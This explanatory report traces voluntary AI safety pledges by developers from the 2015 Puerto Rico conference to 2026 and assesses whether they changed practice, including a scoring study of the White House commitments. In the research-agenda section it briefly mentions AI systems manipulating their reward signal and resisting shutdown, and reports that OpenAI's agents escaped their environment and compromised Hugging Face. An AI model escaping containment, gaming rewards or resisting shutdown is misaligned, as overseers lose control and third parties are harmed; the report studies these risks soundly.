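# Voluntary AI safety commitments by developers, from Puerto Rico 2015 to the present, and whether they have changed practice

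## What is a voluntary AI safety commitment, and how could one tell whether it worked?

A voluntary AI safety commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise about how it will build, test or release artificial intelligence, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Since a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, AI developers have made a long series of these promises, many of them at international summits or at the request of governments. Companies that have agreed to these commitments, called signatories, include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Microsoft and Meta.

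Most recent pledges concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and they repeat the same few promises. A developer promises to red-team its models, which means having people try to make them behave harmfully to find their weaknesses. It promises to report the results in a system card, or model card, the document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, limits and risks. It promises to guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. It may also promise to give an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, early access to its models. Britain renamed its institute, AISI, the AI Security Institute in 2025.

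More ambitious pledges call for a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will measure and respond to severe risks from its models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "if-then" commitments as a key part of these frameworks. For instance, if a model can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, then the company adds specified security and monitoring. A threshold is the level of capability or risk that triggers new safeguards or a halt. The strictest version is a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the company cannot keep the risks below a threshold.

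A commitment is voluntary if it carried no legal penalty when a company signed it, even if a law later covers the same subject. California's SB 53, for example, now sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a borderline case, because companies are free not to sign it, but it offers them a way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes.

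### Four kinds of promise

Individuals sign open letters and statements. These can show that respected people agree about a problem and may change what the signatories work on, but they do not bind the signatories' employers and rarely describe conduct that an outsider could check.

Principles are shared by a group, such as the participants in a conference or the members of an industry association. They tend to state values (safety, fairness, openness) and leave each member to decide how to apply them, so two companies can endorse the same principle and run their laboratories quite differently.

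A government that receives a pledge can later ask what became of it, but has no penalty to apply. President Trump called the White House accord of September 2026 "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), which is a fair description of all such pledges. Some pledges address subjects other than catastrophe. The New Delhi commitments of February 2026, for example, concern research into how people use AI and tests in many languages (ThePrint, 2026, *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’*). Governments sometimes sign alongside companies, as six states and ten companies did with the Paris Call of November 2026 (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*).

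A policy that a company sets for itself is usually the most detailed kind of promise and the easiest to change, since the company can rewrite it alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weak points in AI governance, counts such unilateral revision among the main defects of laboratories' commitments. Self-set policies also overlap with pledges to governments. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised governments that each would write and publish its own safety framework. Anyone checking such a promise needs to read both the pledge and the framework, and ask whether the company published the framework and whether it then followed it.

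### Why companies promise what nobody can enforce

A company that makes an unenforceable promise gives up at least the freedom to do the opposite quietly. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models in use, industry self-regulation is enforced through reputation, contracts and bilateral pressure. A bank, for example, may want a supplier's safety promises written into the contract. Staff matter too, because few people can build frontier models and some of them care a good deal about safety. A public promise helps to recruit them and gives them something to hold their employer to. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) likewise argues that even an environmental pledge that began as a branding exercise could give employees leverage inside the firm.

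A company may also make a pledge in the hope that it will make regulation look unnecessary, or that the eventual rules will be modelled on what the company already does. The signatories of the 2023 White House commitments intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Wang and colleagues also list less self-interested reasons for voluntary schemes. Companies can try out different methods, and they can follow one approach across countries with different legal systems.

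Competition gives developers a reason to break safety commitments. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that safety is often profitable, because safer systems tend to sell better and cause fewer accidents for which the company is liable. A developer that was sure of being first would therefore invest in safety as far as the market, liability law and regulators rewarded it. A developer with a rival may invest less. Suppose that two developers each have a model ready and have each promised eight weeks of testing. If both test, neither loses ground, but if only one does, the other launches first and takes the customers. Each has a reason to cut the testing short whatever the other does, although both might prefer that they both kept their word. Economists call this a collective action problem.

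Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure in today's market, where a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a formal model of a race between laboratories in which a voluntary pledge on speed does not hold. That result depends on the model's assumptions, and speed is probably the hardest thing for a laboratory to promise to give up. Publishing a policy document takes some weeks of staff time, and competition puts very little strain on it. Pledges will probably hold better where laboratories give up less to keep them.

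### From promise to lower risk

A pledge can reduce danger only through a sequence of steps:

1. A company makes a promise.
2. A formal act follows, such as publishing a document or setting up a committee.
3. Daily practice changes: staff run tests they would have skipped, or managers delay a launch.
4. Risk falls.

A hypothetical company, Tarn, promises a government in May that it will test every new frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons and hold back any model above a threshold. In December, well before the deadline, it publishes a forty-page safety framework. Journalists list Tarn among the companies that delivered, which is correct as far as the formal act goes. The following summer, Tarn's testers receive a new model five days before launch, but their tests take three weeks. They run a third of the tests, and on an earlier version of the model. They find nothing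 above the threshold, and Tarn launches the model on time. Tarn has passed the second step but failed the third, which nobody could tell from reading its website.

Even if Tarn then gives its testers the full three weeks, risk may not fall. The tests may miss things the model can do, since pre-deployment evaluations often fail to predict real-world behaviour, as Bengio and colleagues stress. Users may get around the safeguards, or a competitor with no such policy may release an equally capable model the same month.

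Evidence becomes scarcer along this sequence. Anyone can check whether a document exists, but outsiders can't easily observe a company's daily practice, and severe harms may be too rare to count. Bengio and colleagues therefore list an open gap in knowledge about how far developers are meeting their voluntary commitments and how they fit their safety frameworks into the rest of their risk management.

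### Compliance and effect

A company complies with a pledge if it does what it promised, whatever the reason. The pledge's effect is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the pledge. If a company already red-teamed every model and would have continued anyway, it complies with a red-teaming pledge from the first day, but the pledge has no effect on its red-teaming. A pledge can also have an effect even if the company breaks it. If a company promises to test ten models, tests six, and would otherwise have tested two, the pledge has produced four extra tests.

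Compliance with a pledge can in principle be observed, but measuring the pledge's effect requires knowing what the same company would have done without it. Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign may overstate the effect, because careful companies may be more likely to sign, as they have less to change. Suppose signatories red-team 90% of their releases and other companies 50%, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the signatories would have red-teamed 80% anyway, the pledge accounts for 10 of those points, and the other 30 reflect who chose to sign.

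Wang and colleagues scored the companies that signed the White House commitments. The seven that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%, though both groups had had more than 15 months to act before they were scored. The researchers hypothesize that the early signers' business practices were a better match for the commitments. If so, the pledge itself would explain little of the difference.

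### What evidence can help

The most common method is to score companies against the text of the pledge. Wang and colleagues turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each for 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two scorers working separately agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and vague wording in the commitments was a main source of disagreement. A "no" meant the researchers had not found enough public evidence, so a company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero on that commitment. Fourteen companies earned full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many did so because they made no models that produce either.

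Companies' own policies can also be too vague to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and concluded that loose commitments made it difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. Even a perfect assessment of compliance would not measure whether a company would have done the same things without the commitment.

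Timing is better evidence of whether a commitment had an effect. If a dozen companies publish a document in the weeks before a deadline, and few had published one earlier, the pledge very likely contributed. But it may only have sped up a step the companies would have taken anyway, and other causes can arise in the same months. Signatories of the Seoul commitments were due to publish safety frameworks by a summit in February 2025, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one during that year. The EU's Code of Practice, which is backed by legal duties, also came out in 2025 and may have prompted some of them. Timing is most useful for judging formal acts, which have clear dates, unlike gradual changes in how engineers work.

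Comparing signatories with non-signatories helps to rule out causes that affect the whole industry, such as a new law or a public scandal. The main weakness is selection, as explained above. A better design compares how much each group changed over the same period. If signatories improved more after signing than other companies did, a difference that existed from the start cannot explain it. This design requires records of practice from before the pledge, which are sparse for most AI developers. There are also so few companies that one or two can swing an average. Non-signatories may also copy signatories, which would make the comparison understate the effect.

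The best evidence comes from decisions a company made when keeping its promise conflicted with its commercial interests. If a developer holds back a finished model for two months while a rival launches, self-interest becomes a weaker explanation for its behavior. If it drops the promise at that point, the promise had little influence on its decisions. But such cases are rare, and outsiders seldom see how the company reached its decision. A company may cite safety for a delay that was caused by a shortage of computing power. Even a sincere delay that hurt the business might have come from leaders who would have acted on their convictions without a commitment.

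None of these methods is conclusive alone, and researchers cannot randomly assign companies to sign a pledge or not, as they assign patients in a medical trial. A persuasive case that a pledge worked would need to combine several of the methods to show that practice changed soon after signing, that it changed more among signatories than among other companies, and that the change lasted through a time when companies would have gained by reversing it.

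### The main pledges by date

Wang and colleagues give the dates and signatories of the White House and Seoul pledges, and Bengio and colleagues give those of the Chinese pledges and the EU code.

- January 2015: AI researchers, some of them at companies, sign an open letter on safety research linked to the Puerto Rico conference.
- September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announce the Partnership on AI, with a set of shared tenets.
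- January 2017: participants in a conference in California draw up the 23 Asilomar AI Principles.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- June 2018: Google publishes its AI Principles.
- July 2023: seven companies make eight commitments to the White House; eight more companies join in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework.
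- October 2023: the G7 governments issue a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- November 2023: governments sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- May 2024: 16 companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- December 2024: 17 Chinese companies make safety pledges through the AI Industry Alliance of China.
- July 2025: the EU publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which more than two dozen companies sign by December.
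- February 2026: global and Indian companies adopt the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments.
- September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- November 2026: six states, ten companies and four other organisations sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

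## What was agreed in Puerto Rico in 2015, and what did the first industry pledges promise?

The people who met in Puerto Rico in January 2015 agreed that research on AI safety deserved more effort, and thousands of others later signed a letter supporting that view. No company promised anything about how it would build AI. The first promises about conduct came over the next three and a half years from an industry association, a second conference and two companies.

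### Four days in San Juan

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, held the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January, with support from Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific organising committee included Peter Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier.

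About 80 people attended, according to *2015*, the institute's review of its year (Conn, 2015). They discussed AI's effect on the economy, when human-level AI might arrive, and how the law should treat autonomous systems. One session was about whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, was science or fiction. Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke at that session. The programme had no session on what companies should commit to.

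The organisers kept the media out and applied the Chatham House Rule, which here meant that nobody would share another person's talk or remarks without permission. This probably helped researchers air worries their colleagues might have thought eccentric. As a result, though, outsiders have to judge the meeting by its programme, the slides some speakers released, and the two documents that came out of it.

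### The letter

More than 70 people had signed the open letter when CSER announced it on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They recommended more research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed the Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). So did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, Geoffrey Hinton, Stephen Hawking and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. They all signed as individuals. No company endorsed the letter, and no government was a party to it. The signatories did not promise to do or avoid anything, so the letter was not a voluntary commitment in the sense used here.

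The number of signatures rose to nearly 7,000 by the end of 2015 and later passed 11,000. Signers didn't have to do anything else, and few people would oppose research into avoiding pitfalls, so the total shows wide acceptance of a mild proposition.

### The research agenda

A longer paper with the same title as the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), gave the detail and drew on suggestions from people at the conference. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was the institute's president.

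The short-term priorities began with economics: which jobs machines would take over and in what order, what would happen to wages, and whether a basic income would help. Next came law and ethics, including liability for accidents with self-driving cars, privacy, and whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law. The priorities also included how to judge a policy on AI. Two of the suggested criteria were whether anyone could verify compliance and whether anyone could enforce it, and the pledges of the next few years did badly on both.

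For computer scientists they set out four problems:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification. Engineers had done this for an operating-system kernel, but a robot works in surroundings that its designer only partly knows.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does nothing unwanted. A robot vacuum cleaner with orders to clean up as much dirt as possible could empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again.
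- Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means that people can still correct a system once it is running.

The long-term priorities covered the same four problems in systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of a similar system. Validity becomes harder because nobody can write down everything people value, and a very capable system might manipulate its own reward signal instead of doing the task. Russell and colleagues suggested research on systems that infer what people want from their behavior.

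On security, they proposed work on "containers" for systems that might behave badly. This became a practical problem in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Control is difficult because a system pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish the task. Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist shutdown or changes to its goals.

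Russell and colleagues argued that such research was worth a modest investment even if human-level AI was unlikely, just as people insure their homes against fires they don't expect. They recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. A sceptic could accept the insurance comparison and still doubt that research done in 2015 would help with machines of unknown design. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who won one of the institute's grants later that year, proposed to model the trade-off between near-term and long-term safety work. He did not expect superintelligent systems to share the architectures of the day, which was a reason to build up the field's long-term capabilities. But he noted that people are better at answering near-term questions, and that more people could work on distant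 problems later.

### Musk's money

Musk announced at the end of the conference that he would give the institute $10 million for research. He said he was doing so because leading AI researchers were now saying that safety was important. By the end of March, about 300 teams had applied for a total of about $100 million, according to *AI grant results* (Tegmark 2015).

In July the Future of Life Institute chose 37 projects, planning to give them about $7 million and keep $4 million for later, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. The largest award was $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom at Oxford. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, won a grant to study AI systems that act as a human overseer would have wanted. Two years later he co-wrote a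 paper on training AI from human preferences, a technique companies later used in their chatbots. He might have done that work without the grant.

The institute later put the first round at $6.5 million (*2015 AI Safety Grant Program*). In 2018, a second round gave $2 million to ten projects on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's (Conn, 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). Excluding Open Philanthropy's share, the two rounds account for $7.3 million to $7.8 million of Musk's $10 million.

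Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the first round of grants frankly but not independently. Open Philanthropy had helped to fund the grants, one of its programme officers had helped to run the competition, and the institute's staff read the review before publication. By the institute's count, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops.

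The reviewers also asked which projects would have gone ahead anyway. They thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most useful ways to do good, and the reviewers thought these recipients were fairly likely to have done similar work without the grants. They had also become more worried that academics would relabel their existing plans as safety research. If so, some of the 43 papers would have been written without the money, though nobody has worked out how many.

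### Did the conference make safety research respectable?

Conn credits the conference with changing attitudes. She wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand, and that by the end essentially everyone there had signed the letter. But this is the host's own account, and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI's risks are more likely than their colleagues to take those risks seriously. DeepMind's founders helped plan the meeting, so it can hardly have persuaded them to take safety seriously.

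There is better evidence of the letter's influence outside the conference. Open Philanthropy understood that an official at the National Science Foundation, a major American funder of research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell then pressed for language like that of the institute's grant competition in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. This is one of the few cases where someone has traced the letter's influence on another institution. Safety research also had a bad reputation to overcome, since Russell and colleagues felt they had to deny that their agenda was "anti-AI". A young researcher who wanted to work on the subject could now point to LeCun, Hinton and the president of the field's main American association. That probably helped, though nobody has measured the effect.

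AI safety research might have grown anyway. A panel of the same association had studied the long-term future of AI in 2008–09, Stanford had recently announced a hundred-year study of the subject, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014. The large number of applications in early 2015 suggests that many researchers already had ideas for safety projects or could quickly adapt existing ones to get funding. AI then became far more capable. In 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players, and ChatGPT followed in 2022. These advances gave people more reason to worry about safety and companies more reason to hire safety researchers.

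The institute wrote in its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* that the field had expanded since the first round began. That timing fits either explanation. The conference probably led academics to accept safety research sooner, perhaps by a few years. The much larger growth that came later was due more to progress in AI. Neither development shows that a company changed how it tested or released its products because of the letter.

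### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Its interim co-chairs were Horvitz and Suleyman, who had both helped organise the San Juan conference. This time companies made the promises, in eight tenets that every member had to endorse.

Most of the tenets only asked members to make an effort. Members would "seek to ensure" that AI benefits as many people as possible, and would work to protect privacy and keep the technology robust and reliable. The firmest tenet committed them to oppose uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. A member could satisfy nearly all of the tenets by showing some work toward these goals. The tenets required no reports from members, and the Partnership did not audit members.

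Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. That is one member's judgement, but it concerns the effect the tenets were supposed to have. The Partnership has since worked on more specific guidance, such as its 2023 advice on releasing large AI models.

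### The Asilomar Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, which CSER (2017) described as a sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. More than 100 people attended and drew up 23 principles. The organisers kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported, a rule that favours uncontroversial statements. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others signed the principles.

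Several of the Asilomar principles concern conduct. The one closest to the later pledges addresses racing: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Another calls for strict safety and control measures for systems that improve or copy themselves. Both are still relevant. Curi and colleagues report that by September 2026 OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", and that the company acknowledged serious unresolved safety questions about AI that helps to build its successors. But nobody can say whether OpenAI's precautions satisfy the principle, because the participants never defined "strict". They also named no one to check compliance, and individuals signed the principles, as they had the Puerto Rico letter.

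California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). A member of the state assembly proposed a second resolution in 2023, which would have expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" (California Legislature, 2023, *23 Asilomar AI Principles*). Such resolutions place no requirements on developers. The institute returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a third meeting, on AGI, but it produced no comparable letter or set of principles.

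### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. Most of it describes aims, such as broadly distributed benefits and cooperation with other institutions, but one clause is among the most demanding promises any developer has made. The company worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project."

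Such a promise addresses the collective action problem directly, because a developer that drops out of a race no longer puts pressure on the others to cut their testing short. But several conditions must hold before it applies:

1. OpenAI must consider the other project value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the Charter offers no test for either.
2. The project must come close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
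3. The two must agree on terms. OpenAI said that it would work these out case by case, and that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

No outsider has a role in any of these decisions. The clause also doesn't cover a close race. If OpenAI and a rival each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, neither is clearly ahead, and OpenAI could keep competing without breaking its commitment.

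The clause's status in 2026 is unclear. During OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its new for-profit company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, which gave a voluntary document some official backing. But Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's original plan, explains in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not. Given its opposition, the group had no reason to play down what the attorneys general had won.

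Six months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles without the clause. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. That may be right about the company's intentions, but OpenAI has not formally withdrawn the promise, and the Charter was still on its website in August. The nearest wording in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is an expectation of periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Altman does not say what would start such a period, and he does not promise to stop competing.

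By September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI. If OpenAI gets there first, the clause will never apply. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A company that holds this view could also argue that no rival is safe enough to deserve its help. Curi and colleagues describe AI leaders who believe they cannot safely slow the race alone and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI had foreseen the race in its Charter, but in 2026 it was still competing in it. That November, it proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

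### Google's list of things it would not do

Google's AI Principles of June 2018 grew out of protests by thousands of its employees against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. Google announced that it would not renew the contract. A few days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven objectives for AI, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and a list of applications that the company would not pursue.

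The list ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity and search and rescue. The weapons promise was narrow, but an outsider could test it, because a contract for a targeting system would clearly break it.

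There is some evidence that the principles influenced a commercially important decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. The missing certifications might have been enough reason to withdraw. Employees whose protests had already forced Google out of Maven might also have objected to the new contract even without principles to cite.

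Google checked its own compliance through internal reviews. It announced an external advisory council in March 2019 and cancelled it about a week later, after employees objected to some of its members.

Google removed the list in February 2025. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the new principles in a company blog post, citing a global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead it. Both men had spoken at the San Juan conference ten years earlier, and Hassabis had also signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Other developers have also loosened their limits on military use.

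Google now promises to develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with human oversight and in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Its published principles no longer prohibit weapons contracts outright. A critic would have to show that a particular contract's harms were too great for its benefits, and Google makes that assessment itself.

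## What did developers promise the White House, and what did they do?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight safety commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the next year. Researchers later turned the commitments into a test of 30 questions, and the average signatory passed 53% of them. In September 2026, six companies made a shorter set of promises to a new administration and later agreed dates for the first steps.

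### The eight commitments of 2023

President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. The companies then asked for another meeting about cybersecurity, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July the administration brought in Amazon, Inflection and Meta too, and announced its agreement with all seven in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The companies promised to:

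1. red-team their models, using their own staff and independent experts, for risks that include weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with governments and other companies, and join a forum that develops safety standards;
3. protect unreleased model weights against theft, including theft by employees;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
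5. label sound and images made by AI, using watermarks or data about a file's origin;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail, and how they performed in safety tests;
7. support research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. help apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and help people learn about it.

Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. A company either pays people who report weaknesses or it doesn't, but almost any company could claim to be "advancing privacy". The White House did not say how much red-teaming was enough and set up no system for monitoring the companies. O'Brien and Miller, two journalists who covered the announcement, noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

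### Who signed, and for which models

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. All of them signed essentially the same text, although their businesses are very different. Stability AI makes image generators, Palantir sells data-analysis software, and Scale AI prepares data and tests models for other developers.

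Between July and September, the White House made an important change to which models the commitments covered. The July commitments applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House named GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as the frontier at the time. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Suppose the best model in the industry scores 80 on some test of ability, and a September signatory's best model scores 60. If that company builds a new model that scores 70, only the September wording covers it. Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders could have signed and had nothing to test for years. Neither version covers a new model weaker than the company's existing best, even if it is cheaper and far more people use it.

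The July wording is also ambiguous. If "current" refers to July 2023, the wording covers most large models released since. If it refers to the day of each release, the wording covers only a model that beats every other model in the world.

### How researchers scored the companies

Wang and colleagues wrote two to seven questions for each commitment, using the commitment's own wording, and set a criterion for passing each question. They collected the companies' model cards, technical reports, policies and blog posts, then ran an automated search for each of the 480 company-question pairs to find anything they had missed. They ignored leaks, press reports and anything published after 31 December 2024. Where a question concerned a particular model, they judged the company on its flagship model.

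The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the pairs. All four researchers then discussed the 117 pairs on which the scorers had disagreed, and settled on a score for each. If both scorers had answered yes about 53% of the time, the share of yes answers in the final scores, they would have agreed on about half of the pairs by chance. Their agreement was therefore about midway between chance and perfect, which is reasonable for such loosely worded promises, but other careful readers could reach different scores.

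For example, the companies had promised to guard their model weights by, among other things, "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". The researchers passed a company on this question if it had published evidence that only authorised staff who needed the weights could access them. Evidence about access to data or code did not count.

OpenAI scored 1 for describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can use sensitive resources, including model weights. Cohere scored 0. It had written that only authorised employees who needed access for their role could use its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, but it did not mention weights, which are presumably stored on that infrastructure. Anthropic also scored 0, because its policy discussed tools for managing access without specifying weights. Yet Google scored 1 for a general statement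 that it limits access to staff with a business need. On the evidence the researchers list, Google's score is hard to reconcile with Cohere's.

### The results

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, but it had only five months to act and publish evidence, while every other company had at least 15. Without Apple, the average would be 56%.

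Scores varied even more between commitments than the overall average suggests:

| Commitment | Questions | Average score | Question that fewest companies passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Testing for every listed risk (2 of 16) |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Sharing non-public information with government (2) |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% | Detecting insider threats (2) |
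| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 2 | 34% | Starting a new reward scheme (4) |
| Labelling AI-made content | 4 | 92% | Labelling sound (14) |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Publishing tests for severe risks, or red-teaming results (5 each) |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Giving trust and safety teams real authority (2) |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |

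The public reporting scores are the most informative because only this commitment required companies to publish anything. A company that published no report broke this commitment, but it could have kept the others without disclosing that it had.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only five published safety evaluations for severe risks such as biological weapons or child abuse, and only five published the results of red-teaming. The commitments let companies withhold test results that would be irresponsible to disclose. That may explain some of the gaps, but probably not most, because a company can report that it tested for a danger without describing how to cause it. Amazon, Google and Meta described their red-teaming in some detail but left out the results.

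Red-teaming scored only 35%, partly because the researchers wanted proof that companies had tested for all the risks named in the commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic provided it. Google had not shown that it tested for the effects of connecting models to other tools, Microsoft had not shown that it tested for self-replication, and Amazon and Meta had shown neither. Both risks became much more pressing once companies began to sell AI agents, which act on other computer systems with little supervision.

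### Testing the numbers

Wang and colleagues give the average score for the security of model weights as 17% in the abstract of the abridged, published version and 22.9% in its results. The full version has the same discrepancy, but its detailed tables show that Palantir accounts for it. The researchers did not believe that Palantir developed frontier models, so they gave it full marks by default on all three questions. The companies earned 11 of 48 points, or 22.9%, with Palantir's three points included, and 8 of 48, or 17%, without them.

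The written findings still list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero on weights, so the researchers probably changed its score late and did not update the whole paper. It makes most sense to leave Palantir out, since it had no frontier weights to protect. The other 15 companies then average 18%.

Labelling has the same problem on a larger scale. Eight companies, including Anthropic and IBM, received all four labelling points although their flagship models produced no sound or images. Together with Palantir's three points and one for Amazon, whose model produced no sound, 36 of the 256 points awarded in the study were given by default. Excluding those questions for the companies concerned lowers the overall average from 53.3% to 49.5%.

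The promise to label content still looks like a success. The eight companies that made sound or images averaged 83.9% on it, the best result on any commitment. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that sets a technical standard for recording where a file came from. The companies could adopt a shared method instead of each inventing one, and they knew what would count as finishing the work.

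Other scoring decisions made the companies look worse. The signatories had promised to set up a new scheme to reward people for reporting weaknesses "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". The researchers scored these options as two separate questions, so Google received half marks for extending its existing scheme to cover generative AI. If either option counts as keeping the promise, 8 of the 16 companies kept it, and the average score on it rises from 34% to 50%.

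The scoring of red-teaming also produced some odd contrasts. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones but scored zero because it did not say which risks they covered or how it organised them. Cohere passed the question on external red-teaming by taking part in a single public event. Both results follow from the criteria, but few people would conclude that Cohere had tested its models more thoroughly.

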